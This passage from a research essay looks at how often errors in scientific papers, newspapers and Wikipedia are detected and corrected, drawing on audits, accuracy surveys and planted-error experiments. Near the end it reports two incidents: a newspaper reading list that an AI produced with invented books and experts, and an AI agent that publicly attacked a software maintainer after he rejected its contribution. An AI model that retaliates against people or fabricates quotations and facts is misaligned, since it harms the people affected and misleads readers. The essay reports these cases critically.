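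Gross inconsistencies were more common among results that authors had reported as significant (1.56%) than among the rest (0.97%). Nuijten and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that researchers don't double-check results they were hoping for. If so, authors are least likely to catch the errors that favor their own hypothesis.

Journals correct few of these errors. *Correction notices in psychology* (Heyman and Maerten, 2020) examined every correction that three journals published from 2010 to 2018. It found 214 notices for 16,764 articles, or 1.3%. Only 65 of the notices changed any results, and in just three, authors said that their main conclusion had changed.

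The journal *Psychological Science* appears in both studies. Nuijten and colleagues found gross inconsistencies in 6.5% of its articles with readable results, or about 4.7% of all the articles they downloaded from it. Over a later but overlapping period, the journal published corrections that changed results for 1.5% of its articles. If every one of those corrections had fixed a gross inconsistency, the journal would have corrected about a third of the articles that had one. The real share is probably much smaller, because the corrections also covered mistakes in data and analysis that statcheck can't detect. *Psychological Science* issued more corrections per article than the other two journals.

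Of the 214 notices, 181 gave no information about who found the error. In the other 33, the journal had found it in 14 cases, an outsider in 13 and the authors in six. These numbers are small, but they do not support the hope that authors catch most of their own honest mistakes.

Software can find and report errors across a whole field at once. Retraction Watch's *Here's why more than 50,000 psychology studies* describes a project to post statcheck's results for those studies on PubPeer. Authors and journals would still have to act on the results. Running statcheck before publication avoids that step. *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (2024) compares two journals that did this with two similar journals that did not, across more than 7,000 articles. Inconsistencies fell considerably more steeply at the journals that used statcheck, but those journals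 had chosen to adopt it and may have become stricter in other ways.

### Gene names turned into dates

Microsoft Excel converts the gene name SEPT2 to "2-Sep" and MARCH1 to "1-Mar" without warning. Biologists first described the problem in 2004. The converted names are easy to spot because sorting the column brings them to the top.

Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, searched the Excel files attached to papers published in 18 journals from 2005 to 2015. Of 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6%) contained gene names that Excel had converted to dates or numbers. The researchers opened each suspect file to confirm the error, and in several files it appeared in the first few lines. *BMC Bioinformatics*, which had published the original warning about these conversions in 2004, had errors in 13.8% of its papers with gene lists.

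The 2016 paper attracted wide attention in the technology press and on social media, so Ziemann and a new group of colleagues expected the error rate to fall. In *Gene name errors*, Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021) checked 11,117 papers from 2014 to 2020 and found errors in 30.9%. The rate was 30.1% in 2014, 29.8% in 2016 and 31.4% in 2020. The overall rate is higher than in the first audit partly because the new software also recognized dates stored as five-digit numbers, and partly because the new audit covered many more journals. But the researchers used the same method for every year, so these changes don't explain the lack of a decline.

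Publicity seems to have helped when it concerned a particular paper, as in Brookes's comparison of public and private complaints. The gene-name audit publicized a general habit, and authors could read about it without suspecting their own files. Many expert readers didn't help much either. The error rate was 44% at *Nature* and 53% at *Cell*, possibly because their papers come with more and longer gene lists.

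The committee that names human genes eventually renamed the genes, so that SEPT1, for example, became SEPTIN1. The new names prevent the error for people who use them, but not in older files or for many other species. *Gene Updater* still found date errors in 28 of 81 files published in June 2022 that contained gene names. Those files came from journals known to have the problem, so the figure is weak evidence about the overall trend.

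### The Reinhart and Rogoff spreadsheet

Anyone could download the files with the altered gene names, but the best-known spreadsheet error in economics was in an unpublished file. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published "Growth in a Time of Debt", a study of 20 advanced economies since 1946. They reported that when public debt exceeded 90% of national income, economies shrank by an average of 0.1% a year, while less indebted ones grew by about 3 or 4%. Politicians in the United States and Europe cited the paper in support of budget cuts.

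Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the result for a course but could not get the published figures from public data. He might have chosen different data or combined them differently, so in 2013 he asked the authors for help, and they sent him their working spreadsheet. The formula for the average stopped five rows too early and left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.

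Herndon and two of his professors, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, published their critique that April. They calculated that growth in the high-debt group had averaged 2.2%, not −0.1%. The faulty formula accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference. The rest came mainly from missing years of data for some countries and from how Reinhart and Rogoff had weighted countries. One bad year in New Zealand counted as much as 19 years in Britain. Reinhart and Rogoff acknowledged the formula error within days but defended their weighting.

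Economists, officials and journalists read and discussed the paper for three years, but they could not take the first step towards a correction, noticing the mistake, because they could not see the formula. Once Herndon had the file, the remaining steps took weeks. In Bik's cases, by contrast, the evidence was visible in the published papers, and the delay came after she reported it.

Other unpublished spreadsheets very likely contain similar mistakes. Abeysooriya and colleagues cite research that found only seven of 50 sampled business spreadsheets free of errors. Audits of published material can't find an error in an unpublished spreadsheet unless it causes a contradiction in the paper.

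### AI papers checked by an AI model

A language model can look for many kinds of mistake at once. For *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker on OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 randomly chosen papers on artificial intelligence, all of which referees had approved. Of these, 1,600 came from the conference ICLR, 500 from the conference NeurIPS and 400 from the journal TMLR, all leading venues in the field.

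The checker first has one copy of GPT-5 read the paper and list objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations, invalid steps in a proof or a table that contradicts the text. That copy has instructions to ignore matters of judgment, such as whether the work is original. A second copy reviews the list, removes false alarms and marks a mistake as "potentially substantive" if it could change a result or mislead a typical reader. A third stage proposes corrections. The whole process costs less than $0.50 per paper.

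The checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, with an average of 4.7 per paper. The average at NeurIPS rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. At ICLR it rose from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025, and at TMLR from 5.0 in 2022–2023 to 5.5 in 2025. Just over half of the flagged mistakes were in mathematics.

The researchers themselves reviewed all 316 possible mistakes that the checker had flagged in 60 papers. They confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. Many false alarms arose when PDF-to-text software garbled a paper, for example by dropping a square root. The reviewers could see the checker's reasoning, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. However, they supported some of their verdicts with proof. In one case, the checker had objected to a step in the proof of a theorem, and a reviewer constructed a counterexample showing that the theorem itself was false.

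To measure recall, the researchers inserted 90 mistakes into copies of five of their own papers and ran the checker on each copy three times. It found 60% of them on average, with the best results in mathematics (66.7%) and the worst in cross-references (53.8%). Precision and recall together allow a rough estimate of the true number of mistakes in a NeurIPS paper from 2025:

5.9 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 8.2

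This assumes that natural mistakes are as easy to find as inserted ones, and that the checker's precision on the 60 papers applies to the rest. The second assumption is doubtful, because the researchers chose the 60 from papers where the checker had flagged a potentially substantive mistake.

The increase in mistakes over time is also less certain than their existence. NeurIPS began requiring appendices in the main file in 2024, which gave the checker more text to search. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on the first ten pages of each paper and still found an increase. But 60 papers are too few to show whether false alarms were equally common in every year.

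The checker flagged a potentially substantive mistake in 23.8% of papers at ICLR, 30.8% at NeurIPS and 36.0% at TMLR. It rated 76 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as substantive. Human reviewers rated 86 as substantive, including 62 of the checker's 76. One confirmed mistake invalidated three of a paper's four main theoretical results. In a much less serious case, a paper gave the number of steps in a procedure as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table.

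Many of the mistakes would be easy to correct. The checker proposed fixes for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes, and the reviewers judged 157 of those fixes correct. Bianchi and colleagues don't report whether anyone had noticed the mistakes before, so their audit gives the total number of mistakes but not the share that had already been noticed.

### How many of the errors matter

Three of the audits graded their findings by seriousness, which makes it possible to test whether journals leave most of these errors alone because they are trivial.

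| Audit | Papers with any error | Papers with a serious error | What counts as serious here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bik and colleagues | 3.8% | 1.0% | Copied or altered features within an image |
| Nuijten and colleagues | 49.6% | 12.9% | A result crosses the threshold for significance |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 99.2% | about 27% | A mistake could change results or mislead readers |

In each audit, about a quarter of the faulty papers had a serious error. The close match is a coincidence, since the audits defined "serious" very differently, but the objection is clearly right about most of the faulty papers. Ziemann and colleagues found something similar for gene names. In 166 of the 987 faulty files they found (17%), a reader couldn't work out the original names from the rest of the file.

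Even some of the serious errors may do little harm. Statcheck doesn't distinguish a paper's central test from a minor one. Across the psychology articles, the errors raised the share of significant p-values only slightly, from 74.4% when recomputed to 76.6% as reported. At *Molecular and Cellular Biology*, most of the duplicated images were found to be mistakes in assembling figures, though the investigators relied largely on the authors' own accounts.

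Triviality doesn't seem to explain the low correction rates, because journals don't mainly correct the serious errors. Heyman and Maerten found that 46% of the items corrected in psychology notices concerned details such as authors' names and affiliations, references or appearance, while only 17% concerned hypotheses, methods, data or analysis. Bik also told Science Chronicle that the outcome seemed "very random". Similar duplications led to a retraction at one journal and to an erratum or no action at another, and journals never corrected some images that appeared manipulated.

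## Newspaper errors and the few that are corrected

The audits of scientific papers found errors that an outsider could see in the published material. Most errors in news stories can't be found that way, so since 1936 researchers have audited newspapers by asking the people in the stories to check them for errors. One researcher followed more than a thousand stories with errors to see how many the newspapers corrected.

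### The accuracy survey

Mitchell Charnley, a journalism professor at the University of Minnesota, clipped 1,000 items from three Minneapolis dailies and mailed them to people named in the stories. According to Poynter (2012), he asked them about facts, such as the spelling of their names, and about matters of judgment, such as whether the reporter had taken a comment out of context. Researchers still use this method, usually called an accuracy survey.

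The journalist Jonathan Stray reproduces the results of eight of these surveys. Charnley's covered 591 stories and found errors in 46% of them. The later ones, from 1965 to 2005, found errors in 41% to 61% of stories. Some researchers also counted "subjective" errors, such as a missing fact or a sensational tone. In the largest survey, people found some kind of error in 61% of stories and a factual error in 48%.

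Scott Maier, a former reporter who teaches journalism at the University of Oregon, conducted that survey with Philip Meyer. Maier then chose ten of the newspapers and checked whether they had corrected the factual errors.

### Ten newspapers and 23 corrections

According to Slate, which gives the fullest account of the numbers, researchers clipped every locally written, bylined story from each newspaper's front page and metro, business and lifestyle sections until they had 400, leaving out sports, opinion and reviews. Two papers, the *Detroit Free Press* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, supplied only 200 each. The total across all the papers was 3,600. The researchers then wrote to one person in each story who had first-hand knowledge of the events, whom Maier calls the news source. According to NewsWatch's *New revelation* (2007), they waited until they had collected all of a newspaper's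 stories before sending questionnaires, so that reporters wouldn't learn that someone was checking their work.

About 69% of the sources responded, reviewing roughly 2,480 stories. They listed 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 of those stories, or about half. The newspapers had published corrections for 23 of the 1,220, and no newspaper had corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories.

Retellings often confuse the stories with the errors. The conference abstract of Maier's paper, in AEJMC's *Newspaper 2007 Abstracts* (2011), refers to "1,200 factual errors". NewsWatch reports that 98% of "1,220 factual newspapers errors" went uncorrected, though it gives the right count further down. The European Journalism Observatory reports that 98% of all errors remained uncorrected. The paper's subtitle, "Published Corrections Represent Less than Two Percent of Factual Errors in Newspapers", probably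 added to the confusion. In Maier's own later account, in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, the 1,220 are stories and the correction rate is 23 out of 1,220, or 1.9%.

The correction rate for individual errors could be lower. If each correction fixed one error, the newspapers corrected 23 of 2,615 errors, or 0.9%. If each correction fixed every error in its story, and those stories had the average of just over two errors, the rate is again about 1.9%.

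### Where the errors were lost

Maier also asked the sources whether they had told the newspaper about the mistakes, which makes it possible to trace the flawed stories through the later steps of the correction process.

| Step | Stories | Share of the step before |
|---|---|---|
| The source found a factual error when asked | 1,220 | |
| The source said they had told the newspaper | 130 | 10.7% |
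| The newspaper published a correction | 4 | 3.1% |

Sources didn't report the error in most of the flawed stories (1,090 of 1,220). Newspapers failed to act on an even larger share of the complaints they received, acting on only 3.1%. If every source had complained and newspapers had still acted on 3.1% of complaints, they would have corrected about 38 stories. If the same 130 sources had complained and newspapers had corrected all of those stories, the total would have been 149, including the 19 they corrected without a complaint from the source, or only 12% of the flawed stories.

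Those 19 corrections presumably began with someone else, such as another person in the story, a reader or the reporter. They amount to 1.7% of the stories whose source hadn't complained, so a complaint from the source, the person best placed to know, made a correction only slightly more likely. With only four cases, the true rate of response to complaints could be from about 1% to 8%. Even the top of that range is well below the share of PubPeer complaints on which scientific journals acted.

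The survey can't show how many sources had noticed the mistakes before the questionnaire arrived. Some may never have read the story, or may have read it quickly and found the mistake only when asked. They count here as people who kept quiet, although they hadn't known there was a mistake to report.

Ordinary readers seem to notice much less. In a 1999 survey by an American editors' association, nearly a quarter of readers said they saw factual errors, apart from spelling and grammar, at least once a week. If half of local stories contain a factual error, someone who reads two a day reads about seven with errors each week. Most readers, then, either overlook the errors or don't know enough to recognize them.

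### Why sources kept quiet

Many sources told Maier that the errors were too small to bother with. Others thought a correction would do little good, or feared that the newspaper would take revenge. Even fewer people complained in Maier's earlier survey in Raleigh, North Carolina, where only 1% of the 262 people who found mistakes in *The News & Observer*'s stories said they had contacted the newspaper. John Solomon reported on the public radio program *On the Media* that some didn't know whom to call and others doubted that anyone would pay attention.

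People also stay silent about serious errors. Solomon's report aired again in 2003, after *The New York Times* discovered that its reporter Jayson Blair had been fabricating material. The program's host remarked that few of the people Blair had misrepresented had complained to the newspaper. They are unlikely to have thought all of the misrepresentations too trivial to mention.

A person who complains may also need the reporter's goodwill later. Over a third of the sources in Maier's larger survey were government officials, who deal with reporters regularly. An older study found that sources are less critical of reporters they know personally.

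### Why newspapers did not act

Maier writes in Nieman Reports that most American editors and reporters believe a correction "always" follows a detected error. In 2009 the ombudsman of *The Washington Post*, who investigated readers' complaints, found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, some of them five years old. He found that reporters and editors could neglect such requests with little consequence. The newspaper reduced the backlog after calling in 30 editors and other staff for what it termed "remedial training".

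Some of the 130 complaints may never have reached anyone who could act on them. A source who mentions a wrong job title to the reporter at their next meeting has, in a sense, told the newspaper, but the reporter then has to volunteer to admit the error publicly. A journalist who corrects every mistake looks less accurate than colleagues who correct none. Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl (2012), in *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*, compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each person does better by not cooperating.

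Newspapers as a whole may also lose trust when they correct their errors. In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) showed people simulated Twitter feeds in which news organizations retracted false reports. The retractions made people's beliefs more accurate but lowered their trust. Kathryn Schulz, who wrote a book on human error, told Poynter that admitting mistakes inspires trust. That may be true over many years, but the experiment is better evidence of the effect of a single retraction.

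Newspapers and broadcasters can publish far more corrections when they decide to. National Public Radio adopted a stricter policy in 2008, and its corrections page then gained nearly as many entries in one month as in the previous two years. *The New York Times* printed about one correction a day in 1982 and nearly nine a day in 2004. By then it was inviting people to report errors by email or a toll-free number. Neither organization had probably become so much less accurate all of a sudden. Slate's columnist therefore took the *Times*'s many corrections as a sign of rigor.

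### Switzerland and Italy

Porlezza and colleagues repeated the accuracy survey in 2008 with five regional newspapers in Switzerland and five in Italy. They collected 200 articles from each newspaper and sent each article to one of its sources, never asking the same person twice. In Switzerland, 504 of 1,000 sources replied, but only 154 did in Italy, so the researchers treat the Italian results as exploratory.

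| | Switzerland | Italy | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories reviewed | 504 | 154 | 3,287 |
| Response rate | 50% | 15% | 68% |
| Stories with a factual error | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Average severity (1 = minor, 7 = major) | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

The American figures come from 14 newspapers in Maier's earlier survey. Misquotations and wrong headlines were the most common factual errors in all three countries. Swiss sources objected to the headline in 27% of stories and American sources in 15%, which accounts for part of the gap in the overall rate. Porlezza and colleagues suggest that Swiss sources may be less willing to overlook small mistakes. They also note that European reporters tend to review each other's work, whereas American newspapers traditionally had at least two full-time editors handle each story.

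The replication makes it unlikely that the high error rate was limited to the American press or to Maier's sample. It didn't measure how many errors the newspapers corrected, but the Swiss and Italian press had no regular corrections columns, so they probably corrected no larger a share than American newspapers did.

### How far the sources can be trusted

Maier assumed that the sources were right, but some of them surely weren't. A politician may regret a remark and remember having said something milder. When the researcher Tillinghast asked sources and reporters about the same stories in 1982, the two groups disagreed so often that he considered many of the alleged errors differences of opinion. Maier's follow-up reduces this problem by counting only factual errors, such as wrong names and addresses. Misquotations are harder to settle without a recording.

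In 2009, researchers in Ireland checked the facts in 54 newspaper items themselves instead of relying on the sources' judgment. They found at least one error in 29 of the items, or 54%. This is close to the rate that sources report elsewhere, though the sample is small.

If the sources in Maier's study were wrong to report errors in half of the 1,220 stories, and all 23 corrections went to the other half, the correction rate would rise from 1.9% to 3.8%. Sources also miss errors that someone else in the same story might have found, and counting those would lower the rate.

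It matters more that most errors in the ten-newspaper study were minor, such as a wrong age or title, and Maier doubts that newspapers should correct every one. The Irish researchers also surveyed sources, and only 3.4% of the 134 who replied rated the errors they found as serious or very serious. If the same share applied to Maier's 2,480 stories, about 84 would have had a serious error. If all 23 corrections went to those 84, the newspapers would have corrected 27% of the stories with serious errors.

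That is close to the most favorable reading, and it could easily be wrong. The Irish figure is based on about five people, and newspapers also print corrections for misspelled names. The correction rate would reach half only if no more than 46 of the 1,220 stories contained a real error worth correcting. A fair estimate is that the newspapers corrected about 2% to 4% of stories with a factual error, and perhaps 5% to 25% of those with a serious one.

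The newspapers' response to complaints is harder to explain away, because people who took the trouble to complain presumably thought the mistake mattered. Even if half of them were wrong, the newspapers would still have corrected only 4 of 65 stories, or 6%.

### Corrections online

Maier's data come from a time when most people read these stories in print. Many bloggers have since argued that errors matter less online because readers point them out at once and the publisher can fix them immediately. Maier replied in Nieman Reports that independent researchers still needed to test this. A decade later, News Co/Lab's *Journalism corrections in theory and practice* (2019) surveyed the research and found little on how news organizations correct errors in the digital age. It noted that a corrected story never reaches as many people as the original.

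The evidence is mostly anecdotal. MediaBugs, a website that opened in 2010, let people in the San Francisco area report mistakes in any local news outlet. Its creator, Scott Rosenberg, told Poynter that editors had responded well to the reports. A report on a public website is harder to ignore than a telephone call, much as public complaints about scientific images were more effective than private ones. But Rosenberg had an interest in the project's success, and its users had chosen to look for errors.

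Online publication has also made corrections harder to count. Some news organizations "scrub" a faulty story, changing or deleting it without telling readers. People who read the first version never learn of the error, and a researcher who counts published corrections will miss it. Stray has proposed that newsrooms check a random sample of their own stories, such as two a day, and publish the estimated error rate next to the number of corrections. Readers could then estimate what share of errors is corrected, which a corrections column alone doesn't show.

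### An invented book list

On Sunday, 18 May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a "Summer reading list for 2025" in a 64-page summer supplement. Only five of the 15 titles were real. The invented ones included a climate novel called *Tidewater Dreams*, credited to Isabel Allende, and *The Rainmakers*, credited to Percival Everett. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, had used AI to produce the list and hadn't checked the result, according to Connecticut Public's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* (2025).

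Nobody else seems to have checked it either. Buscaglia had put the package together in February for King Features, a Hearst company that sells ready-made material to newspapers. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2025), one of the ten newspapers in Maier's study, later reported that it had printed the supplement on 15 May. Its newsroom had no part in producing such supplements. The owner of the *Sun-Times* told 404 Media that no one there had reviewed the section (*Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*). Any newspaper reader who checked the supplement was therefore likely to be the first to do so.

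Readers raised the alarm on Tuesday, 20 May, two days after the list appeared in Chicago and five days after the supplement appeared in Philadelphia. A book podcaster who calls herself Tina Books posted a photograph of the page on Instagram, and the novelist Rachael King shared it on Bluesky, according to Futurism. The *Sun-Times* responded publicly the same day. Fortune (2025) reported that both newspapers soon removed the supplement from their digital editions.

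These readers could catch the error because they knew the subject and the claims were easy to test. Allende and Everett are famous, so people who follow new fiction would expect to have heard of their latest novels. Anyone who didn't recognize a title could search for it and find no publisher, cover or review. A wrong plot summary of a real book would have been much harder to spot.

The same supplement also quoted experts and professors who did not seem to exist. Indianapolis Business Journal's *Major newspapers ran summer reading list with book titles made up* describes how people noticed these quotations when they examined the rest of the supplement, after the book list became notorious. An unknown professor giving advice about summer activities doesn't surprise anyone, and no real person was there to object to the quotation. Readers found these errors only because one that was easier to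 spot had given them a reason to look. Even then, the *Inquirer*'s publisher said the newspaper did not know the extent of the false material, according to *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage* (2025).

### Invented quotations at Ars Technica

In February 2026 the technology news site Ars Technica withdrew an article that contained quotations fabricated by an AI tool. The article was about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used programming library. Shambaugh had rejected a contribution from an AI agent, which then published an attack on him. The article attributed sentences to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. He pointed this out publicly, and the site took the article down within about a day of publishing it.

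Charnley would have mailed a clipping to someone like Shambaugh. Shambaugh recognized the error without research because the quoted words were supposed to be his own. Other readers could have checked the quotations against his blog, but they had no particular reason to doubt them.

Shambaugh's response was not typical of people in the news. Misquotation was the most common factual error in the American survey, affecting 21% of stories, and few sources told the newspaper about any errors they found. Shambaugh was already following the coverage of his dispute and had a blog where he could reply. The errors were also news because they came from an AI tool and appeared in an article about AI misconduct. A local official misquoted by an AI tool in a story about road repairs would have none of these advantages.

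### Why famous cases mislead

Both of these AI errors came to light within a week, and both publishers acted quickly. But the two cases don't show that readers usually catch AI errors in the news this fast. Famous cases, like lists of retractions, include only errors that someone caught, and they rarely include errors that a newspaper fixed quietly. These two were embarrassing enough for other journalists to write about.

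The delays are misleading for the same reason. Errors that any reader can confirm with a search, like the invented novels, tend to be found within days or not at all, because few people read an old newspaper supplement. A collection of famous cases will therefore show short delays even if most errors are never found.

Maier's data are weak evidence of the same bias in ordinary corrections. Newspapers seemed more likely to correct stories that were on the front page, had many errors or contained an especially bad one, although 23 corrections were too few to establish this. A wrong job title on an inside page is far more common, and the ten newspapers almost never corrected one.

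## Planted errors: what Wikipedia editors, journal referees and doctors catch

An accuracy survey depends on the memory and goodwill of the people in the story. Planting errors avoids that problem. Researchers have planted errors to test Wikipedia, where anyone can correct an article but nobody has to, and to test people with a duty to check, such as journal referees and doctors.

### False statements on Wikipedia

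In 2004 Alexander Halavais, a professor at the University at Buffalo, made 13 false changes to 13 Wikipedia articles. They ranged from obvious to subtle, according to CommerceNet. In two of them, according to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006), he wrote that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse, New York, for four years and that the Disney film *The Rescuers Down Under* had won an Oscar for film editing. Halavais planned to leave the changes up for about two weeks and expected most to survive. Volunteer editors removed all 13 within three hours.

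That is a detection rate of 100%, but the 13 changes were probably not 13 separate tests. *Wikipedia and Worth* (Crawford, 2004) describes how volunteers patrolled a list of recent changes and contributors could ask for alerts about articles they cared about. Once editors had identified one edit as vandalism, they could easily look up every other edit from the same internet address. Someone who recognized the false Oscar could therefore have found the claim about Douglass without knowing anything about him. Crawford also mentions another tester, who made subtler changes and said that nobody corrected any of them.

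P.D. Magnus, a philosopher at the University at Albany, ran a more careful test in November and December 2007, described in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (Magnus, 2008). He put small false statements in articles about philosophers, tried to keep editors from connecting his edits to one another, and counted only responses within 48 hours. According to *48 Hours on Wikipedia* (Anderson, 2008), editors corrected a third to a half of the statements.

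Magnus's *Fibs in the Wikipedia* lists the raw data for 35 articles. Editors removed the false statement from 14 of them (40%) and marked it as needing a source in three more. They left it alone in the other 18.

Magnus didn't fully hide his trail. On three occasions, an editor who removed one of his statements went on to remove two others, so up to six of the 14 removals may have resulted from following the trail. Without those six, editors removed 8 of 29 statements, or 28%. This lower rate is enough to explain Halavais's result. If editors have a 28% chance of noticing each of 13 false statements by itself, the chance that they notice at least one within two days is

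1 − 0.72¹³ ≈ 0.99

After that, the trail leads to the rest.

Some editors removed false statements without necessarily recognizing them as false. One deleted the claim that colleagues had called Martin Heidegger "Edmund II" because it gave "undue weight to trivial assertion". Another removed an invented story about Michel Foucault's paintings within three minutes and sent a scripted warning about unsourced content. Both objections would have applied equally to a true statement. Editors also removed the claim that Hegel had run naked through his house while drunk, but left the claim that Kant's friends had admired and circulated his poetry.

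Editors seem to have caught the statements mainly while they were new. The median response time was 2 hours 15 minutes, according to Anderson, and 15 of the 17 responses on Magnus's list came within nine hours. One exception came just after the 48 hours were up. A vandal had added obscenities to the article on David Hume, and the editor who removed them noticed Magnus's claim that Hume had been a wrestler and marked it as needing a source. The obscenities led the editor to the less obvious error, much as the invented book list led newspaper readers to the invented experts.

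Magnus later repeated the experiment. Wikipedia and its community had changed by then, but *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (Magnus, 2023) reports "surprisingly similar results". In *It took me years to write it* (2023), a blog post about the paper, Magnus considers whether people will simply get used to false statements from AI, as they largely did with Wikipedia's. He recounts a talk in which Jim Hendler replied that Wikipedia also changed its culture and practices to address some of the worries. Magnus notes that something like ChatGPT doesn't have culture and practices in the same way.

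### The ethics of planting errors in public

CommerceNet admired how quickly Wikipedia recovered from Halavais's changes but still called vandalizing it a "terrible idea". Crawford gave Halavais quite a bit of credit for intending to remove the changes. When Halavais became vice president of the Association of Internet Researchers, which offers guidance on research ethics, a reader complained in a letter to Silicon Valley Watcher, *A reader writes internet research ethics org appoints a wikipedia vandal*. Among other things, the reader objected to his use of a pseudonym.

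The critics have a point, because neither the people who read the altered articles nor the volunteers who repaired them had agreed to take part in an experiment. After one editor removed several of Magnus's statements, Magnus waited an hour and a half and put a new one in the article on John Stuart Mill to test the editor's diligence. The editor removed that too and sent a final warning.

Still, Magnus's test probably did little harm, because the false statements were minor and concerned dead philosophers. The same experiment on articles about drug doses would be hard to defend. A much larger version would also be less informative. Anderson reports that Magnus thinks editors would connect more of the edits to each other and respond more harshly, so the test would no longer measure how they treat an ordinary false statement.

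False statements can also spread before anyone removes them. At least one nonfiction book presented Jar'Edo Wens, an invented Aboriginal god, as a real deity before editors exposed the Wikipedia article about him in 2015. The article was a prank unrelated to research, and deleting it did not correct the book.

### Hoaxes that lasted

Researchers can study hoaxes on Wikipedia without planting any, because pranksters have already created enough. In *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) collected 21,218 articles that Wikipedia editors had flagged as hoaxes and then deleted. Since late 2007, trusted volunteers have checked new articles in a process called patrol, reaching 80% of them within an hour of creation. The researchers measured the time between each hoax's patrol and its first flag.

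| Time since patrol | Share of eventually detected hoaxes already flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% |
| 1 day | 92% |
| 1 week | 94% |
| 1 month | 96% |
| 1 year | 99% |

The table leaves out hoaxes that nobody has found. Of those it includes, editors flagged 90% within an hour of patrol and only another 2% during the rest of the day. A hoax that survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year.

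Readers often failed to catch the hoaxes that patrol missed. Hoaxes with more daily visitors tended to be found slightly sooner, but 375 hoaxes received more than 1,000 views before anyone flagged them, and 24 received more than 10,000. An article about an invented war, the "Bicholim conflict", held Wikipedia's "good article" status for about five years.

Kumar and colleagues also showed people a hoax next to a genuine article and asked which was false, without letting them search the web or follow links. People chose correctly 66% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. If they recognized the hoax in some pairs and guessed in the rest, they recognized it in only about a third. They tended to trust well-formatted articles. A program that also considered the creator's editing history and how often other articles mentioned the subject was right 86% of the time.

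These were whole articles, which patrol is designed to catch. Kumar and colleagues could not do the same for single false facts in otherwise sound articles, because Wikipedia has no way of tagging them.

### Citations to retracted papers

A Wikipedia article can acquire an error without being edited if it cites a sound-looking paper that a journal retracts years later. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) found 1,181 citations to retracted papers in the English edition, of which 845 needed correction. Editors had added 608 of those 845 before the retraction and 237 afterwards without mentioning the retraction in the text.

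Editors had dealt with 83 of the 845 before the cited paper was retracted. The researchers followed the other 762 until October 2024, when 278 (36%) were still uncorrected. The median time to correction was 1,344 days (3.68 years), measured from when the paper was both retracted and cited in the article. The researchers estimated it with a statistical method that allows for the uncorrected cases.

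This is a long time for an error that a journal has already announced. An editor only had to learn of the retraction and connect it to the citation, without needing to understand the research. The journals had also taken a median of more than five years to retract the papers.

Shi and colleagues counted a citation as corrected only if an editor removed it or put a warning in the article's text. They didn't count the notices that a program called RetractionBot adds to the reference list, so some readers could have learned of a retraction before the citation counted as corrected. Editors tended to correct citations faster once the bot had flagged them, and when the paper had drawn attention on Twitter before its retraction. They tended to be slower when other researchers had cited the paper often.

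The median delay varied widely by field, from 228 days in the physical sciences to 1,846 days in the health sciences and 2,720 days, more than seven years, in the life sciences. In Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* (2026), Laura Kurek, who studies how Wikipedia's community maintains articles, said the encyclopedia "eventually gets it right" but called the delay substantial. Shi said it was unrealistic to expect editors to monitor every citation and recommended automated tools.

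### Journal referees

Journals can plant errors with less risk to the public because the altered manuscript goes only to referees. Fiona Godlee and two colleagues at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, did this in a trial published in 1998, *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*. They added eight weaknesses in design, analysis or interpretation to a paper the journal had accepted, then sent it to 420 referees. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight.

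The trial mainly tested whether referees did better when they had to sign their reports or didn't know who had written the paper. Neither condition significantly changed the number of weaknesses they found. One group received the manuscript in the usual way, without knowing about the trial, and its results were not notably different. This is some evidence that referees don't read much more carefully just because they know they are in an experiment.

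*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial that randomly assigned 607 *BMJ* referees to face-to-face training, a self-study package or no training. Every referee was sent three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Referees found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

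The training had a small effect. An earlier report on the same trial, from 2004, found that trained referees caught about three major errors in the second paper, compared with 2.1 for untrained referees. The benefit was no longer apparent six months after the training.

A journal normally uses more than one referee, but the second adds less than if all errors were equally easy to find, because both referees often find the same easy ones. Suppose three of the nine errors are easy, with a 60% chance of detection, and six are hard, with a 13% chance. One referee finds 29% of the errors on average, and two together find 44%. If each error had a 29% chance of detection, two referees would find about half.

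Referees can stop a bad paper without finding everything wrong with it. In the trial's second paper, about three-quarters of the untrained referees recommended rejection even though they had found only about two of the nine major errors. Their recommendation protects the journal's readers if the editor agrees, but it is much less useful to an author who wants to correct the paper, since most of the errors would remain in the next version.

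### Doctors checking AI drafts

Referees know that their job is to find fault, but a doctor checking an AI-drafted reply is mainly trying to answer the patient. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), twenty primary-care doctors answered simulated patient messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors.

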